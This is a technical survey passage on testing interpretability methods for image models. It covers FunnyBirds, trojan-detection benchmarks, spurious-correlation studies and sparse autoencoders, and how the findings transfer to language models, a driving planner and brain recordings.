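To check whether a map highlights the right regions, researchers need to know which regions matter. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 species of cartoon bird, each with a different combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Software rendered 50,000 training and 500 test images with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects. The researchers could also render the same bird without its beak, which let them measure how much the beak contributed to the class score.

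Covering the beak with a grey patch in an ordinary photograph would be a worse test, because the patch makes the photograph unlike anything in the training set and the score may fall for that reason alone. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly removing parts from the birds in half of the training images.

One of their scores measures whether an explanation ranks the parts correctly:

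$$SD = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_n \rho_n$$

For each of $N$ images, $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the importance that the explanation gives to each part and the actual fall in the class score when that part is missing. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5. The study covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method. These are the ranking scores for four methods on three standard networks:

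| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Gradient × input was barely better than chance on any network, and no method did well on ResNet-50. RISE's 0.79 was the best result in the study. Methods were generally better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. On VGG16, integrated gradients scored 0.95 for completeness, which combines several checks, such as whether the network gives the same answer when only the highlighted parts remain. But completeness depends on a cut-off for how much of the map a part must contain to count as important, and the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best overall trade-off.

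Another test checked whether an explanation changes with the class it is supposed to explain. For each bird, the researchers chose two other species that each shared a different pair of parts with it. A map for the first species should highlight the first pair more than a map for the second species does. Random guessing would score 0.5, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on VGG16, 0.78 on ResNet-50 and 0.48 on the vision transformer. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests on convolutional networks, but that did not guarantee that its maps would be informative about a transformer.

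BagNet, a network that classifies small patches of an image separately and adds up the results, had the highest average over all dimensions, 0.90. Some low averages are misleading. LIME, which only labels regions as important or unimportant, averaged about 0.3 because the researchers entered zero for the two scores that can't be calculated for it. Its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91.

As Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, the true importances also rest on the assumption that each part contributes separately. If a species' beak and tail are each enough to identify it, both get an importance of zero, just as two units that can substitute for each other seem unimportant when researchers ablate them one at a time. Such cases are likely because the dataset uses only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts. The assumption also suits BagNet, whose design keeps the evidence from different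 patches separate.

### Finding a planted trigger

The tests on cartoon birds start with pictures that contain the relevant parts, but an engineer looking for an unknown fault may have no picture that reveals it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) imitated this situation by planting 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong answer. They changed a small share of the training images or their labels (about one in 3,000 for most triggers) and trained the network further, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

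Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as the smiley face. Four were styles, such as repainting the whole image to resemble jaguar fur. The other four were everyday objects with no ImageNet class in this setting, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". The pasted pictures produced the wrong answer at least 92% of the time, and the everyday objects only 31% to 43%.

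The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task, using images that already contained a pasted trigger. They scored each map by its correlation with the trigger's true location, averaged over 100 images, in the ResNet-50 and in a VGG19 with the same trojans. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the output, beat it consistently. Occlusion may have had an advantage because a pasted trigger is compact enough to cover at once. The researchers warn that it works poorly for very small features, very large features and combinations of features.

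They then tested nine tools that synthesise or search for images that make the model give a chosen answer. The tools had no access to images containing the trigger. For each trojan, 100 people per tool saw ten of its images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group saw the images from all nine tools, bringing the total to 1,000 participants.

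People chose correctly no more than half the time with any single tool. The most successful tools produced adversarial patches with an image generator, or used such patches to search for similar natural pictures. Feature visualization of the output unit worked fairly well with one way of generating the image and badly with another. Visualizing the ten inner units that most affected the wrong answer was less effective than visualizing the output unit. Nobody could reliably identify the style triggers with any tool. Showing people the images from all the tools together gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

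A competition in 2024 used the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best earlier method had helped people identify the trigger 49% of the time, and that a team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with an improved patch generator. Entrants also had to guess four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson found all four, two other entries found three, and one found only the spoon.

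Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, is a variation on TCAV that needs no example pictures. It learns a linear map from CLIP's vectors to the network's activations, which turns a word such as "spoon" into a direction in activation space. It then calculates how sensitive the wrong answer is to each of a long list of words, and does the same for an ImageNet network without trojans. Words that matter only to the network with trojans are candidates for the trigger. Yun's team also used a clean network for comparison. The comparison helps a lot, but an engineer investigating a real fault often won't have a clean network, since any other network trained on the same data may have the same fault.

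### Correlations that nobody suspects

Users of an explanation may also have no idea that something is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade X-rays of knees and recognise breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the spurious correlation, they measured

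$$P\big(f(x_{tag}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

which is the probability that adding the tag to an image makes the network choose the tagged class $j$ when it hadn't done so before. Networks above 0.85 counted as faulty and those below 0.1 as healthy.

They tested four saliency methods, TCAV, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. For the saliency methods, they compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical. These are the results for images with a tag:

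| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, healthy | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, healthy | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. All four methods highlighted the tag for faulty networks, but they did nearly the same for healthy ones. For dogs, the gradient map was even closer to the ideal for the healthy network. A bright tag in the map therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it can reveal a reliance on the tag only if someone thinks to test for tags. Neither TCAV nor the saliency methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

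Users who don't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. The researchers therefore compared the maps of faulty and healthy networks on such images and concluded that the differences wouldn't alert anyone to the visible signals. The evidence for this is less clear. On the bone-age task, the similarity between the maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, which is weak on the paper's own scale. It remains open whether the maps differed more than those of two healthy networks from separate training runs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation do for detecting them.

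A study with 200 people tested the practical side. About half of the participants had trained a model before. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, and only some of them had received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings:

| Explanation | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Healthy, no warning | Healthy, warning |
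|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for. That is fair if the aim is to keep a faulty classifier out of use, but even without a warning, the explanations lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3. The healthy classifier's median rating stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV.

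### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

Newer tests apply the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), usually with artificial activations instead of images. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds activations from known features that are correlated and arranged in hierarchies, as features in real networks probably are. The standard version has 16,384 features, each with a random direction. Researchers can pair each direction an SAE has learned with a true one and average the cosine similarities.

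Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the artificial activations better by exploiting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features. This type of SAE usually had the highest autointerpretability score in the comparison by Chiaburu and colleagues, so the two kinds of test can favour different methods. However, the artificial activations imitate those of language models, and an SAE can score well on them even if nobody understands its features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same activations to evaluate standard benchmarks, by checking whether SAEs that recover more of the true features also get better scores.

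The edited picture pairs that Klotz and colleagues published in June 2026 are among the most recent benchmarks for image models. They were partly a response to an earlier test by Fel and colleagues, who pasted several objects into one picture and checked whether an SAE had a feature for each type of object. Klotz and colleagues thought such collages were too simple for evaluating large SAEs.

In both of these tests, the planted fact is in the picture, not the network. The experimenters know that a bird's breast has changed from solid to spotted, but they don't know whether CLIP represents spotted breasts. If no SAE feature responds, either the SAE missed the feature or CLIP doesn't represent it. Artificial activations avoid this ambiguity, but only because the experimenters build them instead of taking them from a real network.

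### Planted facts and learned ones

A planted fact may also be stored differently from a learned one. Each feature in *SynthSAEBench* is a single straight direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) plants 48 concepts that form curved shapes in activation space, including circles, spheres and spirals. SAEs captured these shapes best when an intermediate number of features could be active at once. In vision, the orientation of a curve may plausibly be such a concept, since a full turn brings the curve back to where it started. If real networks store many concepts this way, an SAE could do well on straight features and still split a concept like orientation into fragments.

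Trojans may differ from ordinary faults mainly in strength. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so trojans may be much easier to find than real faults. They also pointed every tool at the affected class, whereas an engineer checking an ImageNet classifier wouldn't know which of its 1,000 classes to examine, or whether anything was wrong. A tool's success at finding trojans is therefore weak evidence that it would find real faults. Failure seems to be stronger evidence that it would miss them, though the researchers are unsure how much to conclude from it, because their test had only 12 trojans and used multiple-choice questions.

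Developers can also tune a method to a benchmark. The 12 original triggers were public by the time of the competition, so a team could adjust its method until, for example, its image of the fork trigger looked like a fork. The four secret triggers were a better test because teams couldn't tune to them in this way, but they can be used only once, since they are no longer secret afterward. FunnyBirds has a similar weakness, since anyone can generate the true answers. Hesse and colleagues recommend using it alongside benchmarks with natural photographs.

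These tests are more relevant to understanding than to control. A randomisation test can rule out an explanation that doesn't depend on the network. FunnyBirds tests whether an explanation predicts how removing a part from the picture changes the output. Someone who correctly names a trigger can predict the network's answer to new pictures, even without knowing which units detect the trigger.

Networks with trojans could also provide a good test of control, and Casper and colleagues list removing trojans as a possible future benchmark. An engineer would suppress a feature or edit the weights so that a smiley face no longer produces "bullfrog". The experimenters could then check that the network still recognises real bullfrogs and that the other 11 triggers still work, since a precise change would not affect them. An engineer might also remove the fault without discovering the smiley face,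 by training the network further on clean images. That would probably weaken all the trojans together, which would show that the change wasn't specific.

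## Whether results carry over to other networks and to brains

Most of the evidence comes from networks that process still images, often only to name what is in them. Methods developed on such networks may work elsewhere even if the findings don't hold there. Researchers have transferred two methods between vision and language networks, and have tried some methods on a network that plans a car's path and on brain recordings.

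### Circuits, from InceptionV1 to language models

InceptionV1 was easier for circuits researchers to study than a language model is, because many of its units had a recognisable meaning and the weights between two units were the same for every image. In a language model, most neurons are polysemantic, and attention moves information between different positions for different inputs, so the connection between two features at different positions has no fixed strength.

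Researchers dealt with polysemantic neurons by using learned features instead, often from transcoders. They dealt with attention by studying one input at a time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that accepts both images and text. It calculates how much a source feature $s$ contributes to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

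where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection, with attention held at the values it had for that input. If the activation is 4 and the strength is 0.5, the source contributes 2. Software removes negligible connections, and human experts work out the final circuit from the rest.

The multiplication works because components add their outputs to the residual stream. Ding and colleagues point out that the formula holds only while the target feature is among the 1,024 most active, because their transcoders keep only those. If an intervention pushes the target out of that group, its activation drops to zero, which the formula doesn't predict.

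Language researchers thus kept the idea of features joined by weighted connections but gave up on circuits that hold for every input. Researchers have since brought the newer methods back to vision. In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues describe a shift from studying units by hand to automatic searches, including ACDC, which has been used on both language and vision transformers.

### Sparse autoencoders, from language back to vision

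Researchers studying language models adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023, and by 2024 Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas were using them on CLIP and Gorton on InceptionV1. The basic design needed little change, but researchers had to decide which activations to train it on. A vision transformer's class token has different statistics from its patches, so Joseph and colleagues released separate SAEs for class tokens, patches, and both together. In deeper layers, more class-token features and fewer patch features were in use, which fits the idea that information moves from the patches to the class token.

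Researchers also had to change how they examine a feature's effect. In a language model, they can check which next words the feature makes more likely. CLIP doesn't predict words, so they compare its output with a list of texts or use an image generator to turn that output into a picture.

A standard test of an SAE replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model performs. With some SAEs for the vision models CLIP and DINO, the loss fell, which is surprising because the reconstruction leaves something out. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise. That could be useful, but a lower loss doesn't show that the reconstruction is faithful, since a perfect one would leave the loss unchanged.

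### How many features are active at once

Joseph and colleagues, in their work on steering CLIP, found 300 to 700 active features per image patch, compared with an average of 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. They describe the counts as 3 to 14 times higher, but dividing the ranges gives a ratio between 6 (300/50) and 35 (700/20). Patches near the centre of the image had more active features than those at the edge. The class token had few active features in the early layers and many from about layer 6 or 7.

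This matters because superposition works best when few features are active. Suppose $m$ features are active with strength 1, in random directions, in a layer of 768 numbers. Anyone who measures another feature by projecting the activations onto its direction picks up interference of about

$$\sqrt{m/768}$$

With 35 active features, the interference is 0.21, which is small compared with the reading of 1 that a present feature would give. With 500, it is 0.81, so an absent feature could easily look present. Real dictionary directions aren't random, and an SAE's encoder can learn to correct for some of the interference, but telling present features from absent ones still gets harder as more features are active.

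Circuits also become harder to read. If 35 features are active in each of two layers, there are 1,225 possible connections between them at a single position. With 500 active in each layer, there are 250,000.

The difference may come partly from training settings, which largely determine how many features are active. Pach and colleagues, for example, explained 75% of the variance with at most 50 active features. A fair comparison between vision and language therefore needs SAEs that reconstruct equally well. Joseph and colleagues say theirs explain about as much variance as language SAEs do. They also report that CLIP SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active features still had polysemantic features, which suggests that the limit was too strict. But SAEs can learn polysemantic features for other reasons, and the team acknowledges that training methods borrowed from language may not suit images.

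Images may also contain more information per position. CLIP-B/32 divides an image into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide, while GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens. At 500 active features per patch, an image has about 25,000 activations. *Prisma* gives a range of 12 to 74 active features per token for GPT-2 Small, so a text of maximum length has between 12,000 and 76,000. The two models look similar by this count, although one photograph and 1,024 tokens of text don't obviously hold the same amount of content. Repeating the measurement on a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches would help test this explanation, because each patch would cover a quarter of the area.

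Joseph and colleagues also examined an SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. The SAE had 122,631 active features for a single class token, too many for anyone to read through, yet people had used it to steer Kandinsky's images. An SAE can therefore be useful for control without making the representation easy to understand.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports average numbers of maximally activating tokens across layers of about 5 for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA and 9 for DINOv2. These figures measure something different from the number of active features per patch.

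### A network that plans a car's path

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) applied SAEs to a vision system that chooses actions. The planner receives a front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It combines these in a vector of 384 numbers, proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error. The SAE has 384 features, at most 24 of which are active at a time.

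To find out which features could control the planner, the researchers raised each one in steps, in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. They recorded six properties of the output, such as braking and sideways movement. Each pair of a feature and a property gets a control score, which is the product of four measures:

$$\text{control score} = A \times |R| \times C \times Q$$

The effect size $A$ is the average change at the strongest setting, in standard deviations. Monotonicity $R$ is the rank correlation between the setting and the property, so it is near 1 or −1 if each increase moves the property further in the same direction. Consistency $C$ is the share of scenes that respond in the same direction as the average. Selectivity $Q$ is the share of the feature's total effect on all six properties that falls on this one. Multiplying the four means that a weakness in any of them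 lowers the score. These were the best features for five of the properties:

| Property | Effect size | Monotonicity | Consistency | Selectivity | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.715 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.481 |
| Curvature | 0.472 | 0.509 | 0.641 | 0.736 | 0.113 |
| Sideways movement | 0.431 | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.848 | 0.330 |
| Gap between the two best paths' scores | 3.028 | 0.959 | 0.828 | 0.599 | 1.440 |
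| Spread of proposed paths | 0.651 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.410 |

The best braking feature increased braking in all 64 scenes, which is good evidence of control over this output. But few features came close to the best ones. Of the 340 features that were active in at least one scene, 254 scored above 0.01 and only 68 above 0.1. A score of 0.01 is a low bar, since a feature with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, monotonicity of 0.7, consistency of 0.5 and selectivity of 0.3 would pass it. The sweep compared the features only with one another, so it doesn't show how well random directions would have scored.

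A feature's response to images was a poor guide to its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues edited camera images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, then checked whether the features that responded to these edits also affected braking. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.172, which corresponds to about 3% of the variance. The researchers describe the features' visual responses and steering effects as aligned, but acknowledge that some features that respond to the edits don't translate cleanly into braking. Faulty edits may have weakened the correlation.

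A similar mismatch appeared in unedited scenes. For four of the properties, the natural correlation between a feature and the property predicted the direction of the steering effect only 57% to 62% of the time. For curvature it was 40%, worse than guessing. The best braking feature belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving fast and straight ahead, so someone who named it from the scenes where it is most active might well not expect it to slow the car down.

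The abstract highlights that groups of features revealed the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the instruction and the car's past motion alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image was involved in the rest.

In a practical test, a small network trained to correct the planner's choice of path reduced the error by 3.44% when it used SAE features, 2.74% with the original activations, and 2.86% with a new encoder trained for the task. The SAE therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

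In all of these tests, the researchers compared planned paths with recorded drives, without moving the car. They therefore couldn't observe how a steered planner would plan again after its braking changed the images it received.

### Designing images for a monkey's neurons

A stronger test of a model's predictions is to use them on a separate system. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an image classifier to design pictures that would activate chosen sites in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual pathway. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* reuses their recordings and describes the procedure. Three macaques saw 640 greyscale images of objects such as cars, faces and fruit on random backgrounds. The researchers showed each image at least 31 times and counted each site's spikes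 between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. They built a model of each site from the internal activity of AlexNet.

Next, they synthesised images by optimising them for the model's predicted response. This is feature visualisation with a real neural site in place of a network's unit. In one experiment, they tried to drive a single site as strongly as possible. In a harder one, they tried to activate a chosen site while controlling the activity of others, including sites that respond to the same part of the visual field.

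When the monkeys saw the new images, activity at the targeted sites rose above the levels that natural images produced. Bashivan and colleagues also report more independent control of whole neural populations than anyone had achieved before, though they call it "not yet perfect". The size of the increase in activity depends on which natural images were used for comparison, since a photograph the monkeys never saw might have produced even more activity at a site.

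The result is strong evidence for the model's predictions. An image that maximises a neuron's predicted response will excite the real neuron only if the prediction holds, whereas an image that maximises a unit in a network excites that unit by construction. These images also looked quite unlike the ones the researchers had used to build the model. The result also supports generalising from classifiers to brains, because AlexNet had learned to label photographs, not to imitate a brain.

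But nobody had to know what AlexNet's units represent or how they combine to predict a site's response. The optimiser only has to calculate how each pixel affects the prediction. One of the researchers says in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* that the model is useful whether or not anyone understands how it works.

Researchers can control neurons without a predictive model. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, an algorithm showed monkeys a set of generated images, measured a neuron's firing rate for each, and used these rates to generate the next set. Finding images that strongly activate a neuron therefore doesn't show that anyone can predict its behaviour. Bashivan and colleagues provide stronger evidence of prediction because they designed their images in advance.

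Their images are also not interventions on V4 in Woodward's sense, because a new picture changes activity in the eye and in every visual area. The experiment therefore can't show what a V4 site contributes to the monkey's perception. Researchers would have to change the site's activity directly to find that out.

*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* applies the approach to people. It uses AlexNet to predict the responses of brain regions in functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. For each region, the researchers chose the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000, and also generated synthetic images. They report that measured activity matched the targets well. But fMRI averages over very many neurons, so this control is much coarser than in the monkeys.

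By contrast, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for a model of the human brain without showing them to anyone. The images for a face-selective area looked like faces, and those for a scene-selective area contained straight lines. This suggests that the model has learned something about how the brain is organised, but a person has to judge the resemblance, and researchers already knew what these areas respond to.

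### Matching sparse features to brain recordings

If SAE features capture something general about vision, some of them might behave like parts of the visual cortex. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of six vision models and compared the features with fMRI recordings from eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they found the feature whose activations across the photographs were most similar to the voxel's responses.

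The best match had a similarity of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, but the average over voxels and people was only 0.24. The measure is equivalent to a correlation here, so a typical voxel shares about 6% of its variance with its best feature. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each voxel was compared with more than 12,000 features per transformer layer. With 9,000 photographs, the best of a million unrelated features would reach only about 0.05. Noise in fMRI also limits the similarity. Models trained to predict the voxels averaged 0.34 at best.

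The features that best matched voxels in areas selective for faces, bodies, places, words and food responded to the same kinds of image as those areas. This is encouraging, but a feature for hair or skin would also correlate with a face area, because hair and skin appear alongside faces in the photographs. Researchers could test for this by editing the photographs to separate hair from faces and scanning people while they view the edited versions. They would also need to compare SAE features with the models' ordinary units to see whether sparsity improves the match.

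How closely a model resembles the brain depends on how resemblance is measured. Besides similarity, Mao and colleagues measured how well the matched features preserve the relationships between voxels. The CLIP transformer ranked first of the six models on similarity but last on this second measure, scoring 0.188 against 0.501 for MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of images.

*BrainExplore* (2025) trains an SAE on fMRI activity itself. To get enough data, it combines about 10,000 measured responses with 120,000 that a model predicted from images. Because more than 90% of the training data is predicted, some of the features could come from the prediction model rather than the brain. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) instead rewrites DINO's features as sparse combinations of visual patterns and relates these to brain responses, recording where in the image each pattern occurs.

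The approach also works with language. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses SAE features to predict how voxels respond to sentences. Across eight people, a feature related to scenery predicted lower activity in 156 of 160 voxels that respond more strongly to abstract content. This agreement across people makes it less likely that the match is a quirk of one recording, but it doesn't show that the brain computes the feature the way the language model does.

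Interpretable features may predict the brain less well than opaque ones. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes an automatic search for a network made of interpretable visual features. On a dataset not used in the search, the resulting network predicted activity in early visual cortex as well as AlexNet did, but did worse in the ventral visual cortex, which is involved in recognising objects. This resembles image models, where people can explain edges and curves more fully than later features.

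### How far to generalise from image classifiers

The case for generalising is strongest for methods. Researchers have used sparse dictionaries, interventions on features and optimised inputs on networks with different architectures and training, and optimised images also worked in experiments on monkeys. Specific findings about classifiers carry over less well. Units that respond to a single feature were common in InceptionV1 but rare in language models, and the number of active features may differ greatly between an image patch and a word.

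Negative results from image models seem to carry over better than positive ones. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for a classifier, and the driving study similarly found that what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does. Images also make features unusually easy to inspect, so a method that fails on them has often failed under favourable conditions. Methods that depend on sparsity are the exception. If CLIP really uses hundreds of features per patch, a sparse autoencoder could fail there and still work well on text.
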